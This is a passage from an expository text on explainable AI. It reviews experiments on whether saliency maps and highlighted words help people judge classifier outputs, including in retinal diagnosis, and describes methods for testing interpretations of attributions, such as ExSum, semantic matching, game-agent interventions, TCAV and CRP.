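*HIVE* withheld the labels, but people who use a classifier normally see them and know something about what they mean. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people without special training saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Before each question, they saw a short definition of the label and three typical photographs of that class. Half judged photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half judged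 photographs of 120 dog breeds.

One group had only this information. The others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that most increase the classifier's score
- a map from separate software that marks the most eye-catching object and knows nothing about the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier found most similar to the photograph

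The researchers also calculated how well the classifier would do without people if software accepted every label above a fixed confidence score.

For ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, this automatic rule was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a map were right up to 88.77% of the time. For dogs, the automatic rule was right 81.14% of the time. People did worse with the confidence score alone and with every type of map, scoring as low as 76.45%. Only those who saw similar training images did better than the rule, at 82.88%.

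Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because participants knew more about everyday objects than about dog breeds. The classifier, the methods and the question were the same in both cases. A person who sees a photograph of a teapot labeled "caldron" can judge the label herself. But few people can tell an Appenzeller from an Entlebucher, and a map that highlights the dog's body doesn't show them the difference.

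The gain for ImageNet is less secure than it looks. The experiment used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs, and photographs altered to fool the classifier. In an unweighted average over all three groups, the maps made little difference to the ImageNet results.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
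| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Two-thirds of the photographs behind these figures had a wrong label, whereas the classifier labels about 73% of ImageNet correctly. Weighting therefore counts photographs with correct labels, which people should accept, much more heavily. Nguyen and colleagues report that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, which would help more in the weighted figures. Some of the improvement may come from people going along with a fairly good model.

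Compliance can't explain everything, because people who saw the map of the eye-catching object accepted fewer labels and still beat the automatic rule by a clear margin. That map contained no information about the classifier, so it couldn't have helped them by showing how the model had reached its answer. Perhaps they looked at the object more carefully.

When classifying dog images, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar training images were significantly less accurate than people shown only the confidence score. The drop was clearest on photographs altered to fool the classifier. The maps usually marked a large part of the dog's body, and the similar images often showed a breed that a layperson could not distinguish from the true one, so both seemed to support the wrong label.

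Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. These groups are too small for a firm comparison, but knowing how the map works gave the researchers no obvious advantage over laypeople.

### Highlighted reviews

Bansal and colleagues tested whether highlighted words help when neither the person nor the model is clearly better. They asked crowdworkers whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and chose 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind so that the model was right 84% of the time, about as often as people. LIME provided the highlights. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether it was correct. They earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach just by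 following the model.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's answer and confidence score, but without highlights, they reached 89%, more than people or the model alone. Adding highlights did not change accuracy significantly (88%). Highlights also gave no significant benefit on the book reviews.

The flat average combined two opposite effects, much as in the invented example. For beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hindered them when it was wrong. One likely reason is that highlights affect what people read. A film review might open with praise for the special effects and end in disappointment. If the model wrongly classifies it as positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may not read the rest.

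The researchers tried to correct this by also highlighting words for the opposite answer, in a different colour. Another version did so only when the model's confidence was below its median, about 89%. People then agreed with the model less often when it was uncertain, as intended, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. They apparently found it easier to doubt an answer than to work out the right one. The model also made some of its mistakes with high confidence, when this version highlighted no words for the opposite answer.

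Better highlights didn't solve the problem either. In one condition, a researcher picked the most convincing phrase for each answer by hand. Among participants who judged beer reviews, 70% found the assistance useful with these highlights, compared with 57% who saw only the confidence score, but accuracy did not improve significantly. As with the students' trust ratings, people's opinion of the assistance did not reflect how well it worked.

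Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, highlights made people about 5% more accurate than the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues note that most of the model's mistakes on books were ones people rarely made on their own. After seeing the model fail on easy reviews, participants may have learned to ignore it, and more of them said they had. The highlights may have made obvious mistakes easier to see, but they helped people who could already recognise those mistakes.

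Other methods change when people see the advice or how much they have to think about it. Raees and Papangelis classify "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a case before they accept an answer, as helpful for appropriate reliance. They list highlighting and other feature-based explanations, along with displays of the model's uncertainty, under "no effect". Their review counts findings but doesn't estimate effect sizes. Of its 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople or crowdworkers and seven used simulated models. The review therefore supports caution about highlights in general more than any conclusion about doctors.

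### Ophthalmologists and retinal images

Unlike these participants, doctors can often judge an image for themselves. Sayres and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease for which Sundararajan and colleagues compared displays of attribution scores. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, Sayres and colleagues found that a model's grades together with heatmaps made readers of retinal images more accurate.

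*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients. Ophthalmologists who used the system were more accurate than both unassisted experts and "the model predictions alone". They were slower at first but became faster with practice. They also grew more confident, especially when they saw both the grades and the heatmaps.

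If that comparison with the predictions alone refers to the model working without a doctor, the experiment found complementary performance, but the grades could have provided all of the benefit. Only a comparison between doctors who saw grades alone and doctors who saw grades with heatmaps can show what the heatmaps added. Greater confidence doesn't show that the heatmaps improved decisions, since people in other experiments became more confident or more trusting without becoming more accurate.

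The review also reports that assistance made doctors less accurate for patients who did not have the disease. How much this matters depends on how many such patients there are. Suppose assistance raises the share of diseased eyes that doctors detect from 80% to 90%, and lowers the share of healthy eyes they correctly clear from 95% to 92%. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 1,000 eyes.

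| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 diseased and 500 healthy eyes | 875 | 910 |
| 100 diseased and 900 healthy eyes | 935 | 918 |

These invented numbers show how assistance could raise the same doctors' accuracy in an experiment with many diseased eyes and lower it in a screening programme, where most eyes are healthy. Accuracy counts missed disease and false alarms equally, but a clinic might still want the assistance because missing a disease that causes blindness is worse than a false alarm.

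Heatmaps may contribute to false alarms. If the software normalises each map separately, even a healthy retina's map has a bright patch, and a doctor could mistake a harmless spot there for a lesion. The model's grades could also cause false alarms, and the reviews don't separate the two effects. The system's designers offered a way to switch the assistance off, which would let a doctor form an opinion before seeing the patch.

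### When a map disagrees with an expert

To detect early retinopathy, an ophthalmologist checks for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Suppose a model predicts disease, but the map highlights the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and leaves the microaneurysms dark. This could happen for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

The attribution method may have failed to show what the model used. In a case study in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*, three methods produced different maps of the same retinal photograph, although one method was designed for transformers, another kind of network, so the maps may not all have explained the same model. Grad-CAM's map emphasised the optic disc and missed microaneurysms towards the edge. Its coarse grid makes such an omission likely. In a standard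 ResNet with an image 224 pixels wide, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, much larger than a microaneurysm. If the map has missed what the model used, the prediction may still be sound, and the right response is to disregard the map.

Alternatively, the map may be faithful and the model may have learned a shortcut, as Sundararajan and colleagues suspected when a retinal map highlighted a notch in the photograph. Such a model could work well in the hospital that supplied its training images and fail elsewhere. The right response is to investigate the model, although its prediction for this patient could still be correct.

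The expert's expectation may also be wrong. A model learns from labels and doesn't have to use the same criteria as doctors. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* that researchers had not investigated whether these classifiers follow the same grading scale as human professionals. A model could respond to a real sign of disease in a place where doctors don't usually look. Rejecting its prediction would then be a mistake, and the map might be a reason to study that part of the eye.

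A doctor can't distinguish these cases using a single map. A strange map is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients, and a strange map appears with 20% of its right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 predictions, 220 would have a strange map, and 180 of those would be right. If a doctor rejected every prediction with a strange map, 82% of the rejected predictions would be right, even though strange maps are twice as common with wrong predictions as with right ones.

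Researchers often score maps by how well they overlap with an area that people have marked. When Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how accurately people decided, the highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Kim, Meister and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between a map's overlap with the object and people's confidence in the prediction. An overlap score can show that a method locates a tumour badly, but not that the model recognised the tumour or that a doctor who sees the map will make a better decision.

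### Whether the reader can check the answer

Some highlights help people decide, but most do not. Fok and Weld suggest this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. In their view, whether it describes the model's reasoning matters little for a single decision.

Their clearest example is a maze. A model predicts that there is a way from the entrance to the exit and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a person can quickly check the highlighted one by following it with a finger. They can then accept the answer with certainty, without knowing how the model reached it. The highlight would be just as useful if the model had used a different method and drawn the path afterwards.

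Suppose that solving a problem takes time t, checking a highlighted answer takes time c, and the model is right with probability p. A person who checks every answer and solves the problem only when the check fails needs an average of

c + (1 − p)t

If solving a problem takes 60 seconds, checking the model's answer takes 10, and the model is right 70% of the time, then checking first and solving only when the answer is wrong takes 28 seconds on average. Checking first saves time whenever c < pt, where c is the checking time, p is the model's accuracy and t is the solving time. A model that is less accurate than the person can therefore be useful if the check is quick and reliable.

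A highlight can be enough to verify a model's answer to one question but not to another. Suppose a model says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. If the model instead labels a film review "positive" and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the film. Bansal and colleagues' highlights were of this second kind.

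Fok and Weld collected 29 experiments and noted whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer and whether people and model together outperformed either alone, which is called complementary performance. The explanation allowed verification in five experiments, which included mazes, trivia and questions about Wikipedia. Complementary performance occurred in all five and was credited to the explanation. It also occurred in three of the other 24, but confidence scores without an explanation had achieved it there too.

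This perfect division is somewhat suspect, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when they already had the results. At least one of their entries is also debatable. They record no complementary performance for Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants beat the automatic rule on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points when they saw maps. Complementary performance also requires beating people who work without the model, and the experiment had no such group. The five successes also differ from the rest in that most used written explanations and two let people interact with the model.

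The argument still fits the experiments on highlights better than the idea that highlights calibrate trust. Participants could check the labels of ImageNet photographs by looking, but not the labels of dog breeds. They caught the model's mistakes on book reviews that they could easily classify themselves. The argument is also consistent with Müller's conclusion that maps help when a task depends on knowing where something is, since a person who knows where to look can often judge what is there.

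Suspicious highlights are a partial exception, because they can expose a bad answer even though they can't verify a good one. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer model that highlights an artefact outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare among ordinary decisions. Models often make mistakes for plausible-looking reasons, and then nothing about the highlight looks wrong. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who notices the artefact still has to make the diagnosis from scratch. This may be why strange highlights are more useful to developers, who want to know whether a model will fail elsewhere, than to a doctor treating one patient.

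In medicine, whether a highlight helps verify a model's answer depends on the question as well as the image. If a highlight draws an ophthalmologist's attention to a microaneurysm she had missed, she can look at it and confirm it is there. She doesn't need to know whether the model responded to its colour, its edge or something next to it, because she is now judging the retina, not the model. The ambiguity of highlighted regions, which makes it hard to learn about a model, therefore does little harm here. But if the model reports a healthy retina, no highlight can confirm it, because she would have to examine the whole image.

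Explanations that use named variables can also leave people unable to check a prediction. A clinician may understand that blood pressure raised a patient's predicted risk of deteriorating after leaving intensive care, but she can't check whether the patient will deteriorate because that hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld's collection includes several experiments of this kind, on reoffending, loans and sepsis treatment, and none found complementary performance.

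For decisions like these, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that qualified experts, rather than individual users, test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People would then rely on the system because of its record, not because of an explanation. A clinic can use that record to decide whether to use a model at all, since it shows how often the model is right. But it doesn't show which of today's predictions is wrong, so a doctor still needs something in the patient's own data that she can check.

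## How to test a reading of a highlight

A developer who has looked at a few saliency maps might say that her dog classifier "looks at the tail". No observation could prove her wrong, because she hasn't specified which photographs the claim covers or how much of the attribution has to fall on the tail. She can specify both in advance and then check the claim against many maps. She can also change the tail in a photograph and see whether the model's output changes.

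### Rules for words

Checking many maps is easiest with text, because software can find the words a claim is about. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a language model that classifies sentences by sentiment. In one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" the highest score, 0.48, and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might well conclude that very positive words get high scores and that the model ignores function words.

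*ExSum* rewrites such a conclusion as a rule with two parts: the words it applies to, and the range in which their scores should lie. Here the rule applies to every word that is more positive than "memorable", according to ratings supplied with the dataset, and the range is 0.48 to 1. Three measures describe the quality of a rule:

- *Coverage* is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
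- *Validity* is the share of those words whose scores lie in the range.
- *Sharpness* is the chance that a random word's score lies outside the range, so a vague rule has low sharpness.

The rule about positive words covers 1.6% of all words. The table shows its other two measures, along with those of a looser version.

| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
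| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The reader's conclusion was wrong for almost every word it covered. The looser version was usually right, but about 71% of all words would fit it. Only 64% of function words had scores within 0.05 of zero, which was fewer than expected.

Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules that together cover every word. On new sentences the rules had a validity of 89.4%, but random scores would have fitted them about 74% of the time, so even this careful effort produced only a crude description. They also had software imitate people who generalise from one, ten or thirty maps. With ten maps, only one approach produced a rule that was right more than 80% of the time. Rules that started from a belief about how the model works generally had low validity, as you would expect from confirmation bias.

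### From words to regions

A rule about positive words can't be transferred directly to photographs, because no pixel has the label "tail". Cinà and colleagues therefore extended the method to patterns of pixels by using labelled regions. For the dog classifier, the procedure would go as follows:

1. *Say when the claim applies.* For example, it might cover photographs with a visible tail that the model classified correctly.
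2. *Say what the explanation should then look like.* For example, at least 30% of the attribution should fall inside a box around the tail.
3. *Choose a distance between explanations.* Tails appear in different places, so comparing two maps pixel by pixel would be useless. The distance should depend only on what the claim is about.
4. *Choose a reference.* This is the map of an image that satisfies the claim, and the other maps are measured against it.

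For images, Cinà and colleagues ignore the signs of the scores and compute the share of attribution inside the box:

sᵢ = (sum of |score| inside the box) / (sum of |score| over the whole image)

The distance between image i and the reference c is the difference between their shares, d(i, c) = |sᵢ − s_c|. Three measures then describe the match:

- *Validity* is the proportion of images satisfying the first condition that also satisfy the second, or P(explanation as predicted | claim applies).
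- *Median distance* is the median of d(i, c) over the images. A low value means that most maps resemble the reference.
- *AUC* is the chance that a random image that satisfies the claim is closer to the reference than a random image that does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose two classifiers have the following shares of attribution inside the tail box for the same five photographs. Image 2 is the reference for both.

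| Image | First model, share | First model, distance | Second model, share | Second model, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 (reference) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

In both models, images 1, 2 and 3 reach the threshold of 0.30, so validity is 3/5, or 60%. The median distance is 0.10 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. Cinà and colleagues don't rely on validity alone because a model with similar maps can have the same validity as one whose maps vary widely.

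The AUC compares each of the three images that satisfy the claim with each of the two that don't, which makes six pairs. In all six, the image that satisfies the claim is closer to the reference, so the AUC is 1 for both models. If image 3 is the reference for the first model, image 1 is at a distance of 0.15 and image 4 at 0.10. This puts one pair in the wrong order, and the AUC falls to 5/6, or 0.83. Cinà and colleagues reduce this dependence on the choice of reference by using every image that satisfies the claim as the reference in turn and reporting the spread of results.

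A high AUC is less informative here than it sounds because the share of attribution in the box determines both whether an image satisfies the claim and how far it is from the reference. Any image between the threshold and the reference is closer to the reference than every image below the threshold. The AUC therefore mainly reflects how the shares are spread around the threshold.

The result also depends on which columns the distance includes. Cinà and colleagues tested the claim that x₁ has a positive score when x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0, using their artificial table, in which the effect of x₁ depends on x₃. When the distance included the scores of all three columns, the median distance was 0.20 and the AUC was 0.99. When they left out x₂, which the claim doesn't mention, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. They concluded that the match was reasonable. But leaving out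 a column can't increase this kind of distance, so some of the drop in distance was automatic, and the AUC got slightly worse. They give no cutoff for either measure, so a user still has to decide what counts as failure.

### Shapes, photographs and questions

Cinà and colleagues then trained a network on synthetic images of four to nine coloured squares and rectangles, only one of them red. The network had to decide whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others. A shape counts as big if its area exceeds

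T = Max − k(Max − Min)

where Max and Min are the areas of the biggest and smallest shapes, and k is a random number close to 0.29. If the biggest shape has 1,000 pixels, the smallest has 200 and k is 0.29, the threshold is 768 pixels.

The network was right on 91.5% of the test images, so one might expect its maps to highlight the red shape. Cinà and colleagues tested claims such as "at least 10% of the attribution falls on the red shape" and "less than 5% does, and the prediction is correct". The median distances were typically about six percentage points, so if the reference has less than 5% of its attribution on the red shape, at least half the images have less than about 11% there. The researchers write that the red shape's contribution was limited in *all* the explanations, but a median can show this for only half of them.

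Cinà and colleagues then added the biggest and smallest shapes, which determine the label together with the red one. The three shapes combined still tended to receive less than half of the attribution. They conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations, but don't identify them.

For real photographs, they used VOC2006, a collection with boxes around vehicles, animals and people. A network that detected whether a photograph contained a vehicle was right 87.6% of the time. The median distance was about 0.45 both when the reference had at least 90% of its attribution on the target objects and when it had less than 10% there. Both results imply that about half of the network's attribution typically fell on the objects, and the researchers conclude that the network focuses substantially on them, as it should.

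The clearest result came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs. Cinà and colleagues trained one BERT language model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, and another on about as many questions with answers spread over the paragraph. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on the first sentence. For the biased model, the share was usually about half or more, wherever the answer was. For the other model, it was usually between 10% and 20%. The two models gave similar results when the answer was in the first sentence and they found it, so the test did not flag a justified focus on that sentence as bias.

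The researchers in this experiment knew which model was biased, which was not the case with the shapes and photographs. They could confirm the bias without attributions, because the biased model did well on questions about the first sentence and poorly on ordinary ones. They also had an unbiased model for comparison. Someone with only one model would have to decide whether a 50% share for the first sentence was too high.

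### Whether a low share reveals a shortcut

The conclusion about the synthetic shapes assumes that almost all the attribution for a good network would go to the three shapes that determine the label. But a network has to compare all the shapes to find the biggest, so an attribution method can correctly assign some attribution to the others.

Suppose an image contains shapes of 1,000, 900 and 200 pixels, and a perfect model outputs the area of the biggest. The 900-pixel shape changes the output whenever it is added before the biggest one, so its Shapley value is about 417, compared with 517 for the biggest and 67 for the smallest. A shape that doesn't affect the final answer receives 42% of the attribution, although the model makes no mistakes and uses no shortcut. This calculation removes whole shapes, whereas the experiment scored pixels, so it can't show how much of the network's attribution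 arose this way.

The size of the boxes also matters. If a shape covers 3% of an image and receives 10% of the attribution, it receives over three times as much as it would if the attribution were spread evenly. If a bus fills half a photograph, an even map would put 50% of the attribution in its box, which is about the share that boxes typically receive on VOC2006. Cinà and colleagues compare the shares with fixed thresholds, not with the area of the boxes. Adding up absolute values makes this more of a problem, because small, meaningless scores across a large background don't cancel out.

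A model may also have a good reason to use the background. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes features that carry no information about the label but help a model remove noise from features that do. Statisticians call these suppressor variables. The paper suggests lighting in photographs as an example.

To adapt their simplest case, suppose a model has to judge how light an object's own colour is. The brightness of the object's pixels is its colour plus the lighting, and the brightness of the background is the lighting alone. The model subtracts the second from the first, so with a colour of 0.3 and lighting of 0.5, it correctly computes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the object 0.8 and the background −0.5, so 38% of the absolute attribution falls outside the object. The model needs the background to get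 the right answer, though a reader might mistake its use for a shortcut.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of image benchmarks, treats a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so it counts attribution to a background without that association as a false positive. But a model that subtracts the background does use it, so the attribution score describes the model faithfully. A highlight outside the object therefore does not by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut.

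The procedure also depends on the attribution method. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that a match gives no reliable information if the scores misrepresent the model. They tested only SHAP. They also found that results can change with the exact wording of a claim. In the five-image example, lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% raises the first model's validity from 60% to 80%.

Finally, someone has to label the regions, and a developer can draw a box around a tail but not around the lighting. Even a perfect result for the tail would show only that the attribution is in the right place. In the striped-patch example, all three models would have passed a test of the patch's share, even though one measured brightness and the other two measured different kinds of contrast.

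### Interventions in games

Changing the input tests the claim about the model without first assuming that the scores are faithful. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) applied this idea to agents, programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. All 46 included the interpretation that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

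Some of these claims are very hard to disprove. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would rule out such a mistake. Atrey and colleagues propose stating claims in a fixed form instead: a certain object is highlighted, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour.

The researchers tried this on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Skilled agents often make a tunnel through the wall, and the map of one agent highlighted the tunnel. This suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow a tunnel to a new position. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways in an editable version of the game. The highlight became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball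 and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. But this part of the study measured the map after the change, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at every tunnel and still have maps that highlight only some of them.

The experiment on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, also measured behaviour. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, showing random numbers, keeping it fixed, and counting down from 3,000. The agent collected fewer points, often because it died early, and the size of the drop varied between the changes, but the highlight on the score stayed almost the same. The agent's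 play depended on the number, as the map suggested, but the map didn't show which changes would matter. Some of the drop may have occurred because the agent had never seen such displays in training.

Their last claim rested on an impression, formed while watching the maps, that enemies near the player were highlighted more strongly. Before any intervention, measurements from 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and the strength of its highlight. Moving the enemies confirmed this. Checking an impression against many maps, as in the semantic match procedure, is enough to reject a mistaken description of the maps themselves.

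Pong, a simple tennis game, shows what such a check would miss. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that an agent preparing to return the ball attended to little except its own paddle, "not even the ball". For other agents, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) shows maps that highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, an agent that had easily beaten its opponent could no longer return the ball. The highlight on the opponent's paddle was correct and might well have been consistent over thousands of frames, but only hiding the paddle showed that the agent couldn't play without it.

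### What an edit really changes

An intervention can also distinguish properties that occupy the same pixels. A box around the tail would be in the same place whether the model uses the tail's shape or its fur. A developer can replace the fur and keep the outline, or shorten the tail and keep the fur, and see which change affects the output.

But she can test only the changes she thinks of. In the worst-case analysis by Bilodeau and colleagues, five random changes to a single pixel are enough to detect an effect with a probability of about 92%. Under the same assumptions, ten pixels require about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so she cannot try every possible change to a tail. Saliency maps can still help her choose what to try, which is why Atrey and colleagues call them exploratory.

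The result also depends on how the developer makes the change. In the lighting example, dimming the whole scene from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers both the object and the background by 0.3, and the model's output stays at 0.3. Blackening only the background raises the output to 0.8. So the output depends on the background pixels but not on the lighting. A developer who only blackened the background could think the model was using a shortcut when it was correcting for lighting, and a reader of the map could make the same mistake.

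Software that edits photographs from written instructions makes such tests easier. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a classifier, edits images to test them and records how the classifier's confidence changes. But the edits can change things they were meant to leave alone. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), an instruction to darken or brighten the background but leave an animal's fur alone sometimes changed the animal more than the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that edits meant to remove something from pictures of cars repainted the entire background, including another object that might have influenced the classifier. If the output changes after such an edit, it is impossible to tell which alteration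 caused it.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) controls for part of this problem with a sham edit, which puts images through the same editing process but keeps the suspected cue. If the output changes as much after the sham edit as after the real one, the editing itself is a likely cause. A sham edit can't help if the real edit also removes a second cue.

A single edit can also miss a cue that attributions would reveal. In the example of the X-ray with two identical hospital stamps, covering only one changes nothing, but Shapley values assign credit to both. A developer who measured attribution shares over many X-rays could therefore find that stamps regularly receive a large part of the total, and would then know to cover both.

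## Adding names to highlights

In each of these tests, the developer herself had to think of the property, such as the fur on a tail or a hospital stamp. Other methods try to report both where a region is and what the model found there. They score named concepts directly, or attach a name or a set of sample pictures to a highlight. The names come from pictures an analyst has collected, a reader's impression of sample images, or labels on regions of the image.

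### Concept vectors

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures whether a class depends on a concept that the analyst chooses. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, she would proceed as follows:

1. *Collect examples.* She gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of the researchers' tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
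2. *Find a direction.* Software runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer, which form a list of numbers for each picture. It then fits a linear boundary between the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
3. *Measure sensitivity.* For each zebra photograph x, software computes the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h calculates the "zebra" score from them. S(x) is the slope of the score as the activations move slightly towards "striped".
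4. *Count.* The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
5. *Repeat.* Software runs the procedure again, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. The analyst keeps the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

In TCAV, the analyst supplies the name "striped" before the software computes anything. The score is for a whole class rather than a region of one photograph, so TCAV doesn't produce a highlight.

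Concept vectors can distinguish models whose heatmaps look the same. Of the three models of a striped patch, A adds up brightness, B measures contrast in either direction, and C counts contrast as positive only when the first pixel of each pair is brighter. The four pixels serve as the layer here. If the first pixel of each pair is brighter in all the analyst's striped examples, and her other pictures are plain grey, the concept vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

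| Model | S, stripes as in the examples | S, stripes swapped | TCAV score if both kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 2.5 | −2.5 | 50% |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |

Blacking out the patch gave all three models the same score, but S distinguishes model A from the other two. Model B's result is misleading, because the model responds only to stripes but gets 50%, which the significance test treats as no relation. Adding swapped stripes to the examples wouldn't help, because grey lies halfway between the two patterns and no linear boundary can separate it from both. A deeper layer that already encodes contrast might solve the problem. The result depends on the examples and the layer as well as the model. The TCAV score also ignores the size of S, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect scores 100%.

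In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that "striped" mattered for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "female" for aprons. They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy and found that a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly high score for the grade "mild". The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and a doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. She could suggest this because the score was for a sign she knew. But the 50 people in the caption experiment saw only saliency maps, so that experiment does not show whether people would understand a model better from concept scores.

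### One map for each channel

With TCAV, the analyst can test only the concepts she thinks of. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from the network's own units instead. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on LRP, which gives each unit j a relevance Rⱼ and divides it among the unit's inputs:

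relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. CRP uses the same calculation but keeps only one channel's relevance at a chosen layer (a channel is a feature map, as in Grad-CAM) and sets the rest to zero. This gives a separate map for each channel.

Suppose that two channels have relevances of 6 and 4, and that both receive their input from the same two pixels.

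| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Map for channel A | 4 | 2 |
| Map for channel B | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary LRP map | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary map colours both pixels equally. The separate maps show that pixel 1 mattered mostly through channel A and pixel 2 mostly through channel B.

The channels are identified only by number. To show what a channel responds to, software searches a collection for the images in which it was most relevant to the class and displays the relevant parts. A reader then names the channel based on these samples. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. Achtibat and colleagues named the most relevant channels "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", among others. The dots on the bird's body were the most relevant feature. The researchers state that the names reflect their own "subjective understanding" of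 the samples.

In September 2022, the researchers compared CRP with four kinds of heatmap in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 25 people per group. They had trained two networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
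|---|---|---|
| CRP with sample images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

SHAP and LRP did worse than Grad-CAM but better than Integrated Gradients. People who saw CRP gave the lowest clarity ratings, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, so people's opinions were again a poor guide to how well they did.

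CRP's advantage is large, but participants knew which artefact to look for, and a black border is easier to recognise than whatever a network uses to tell two kinds of fox apart. The study also can't separate the effect of the channel maps from that of the sample images.

### Recurring parts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, took that test. Their method looks for patterns of activation that recur across many pictures:

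1. *Cut crops.* Software collects the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into smaller pictures.
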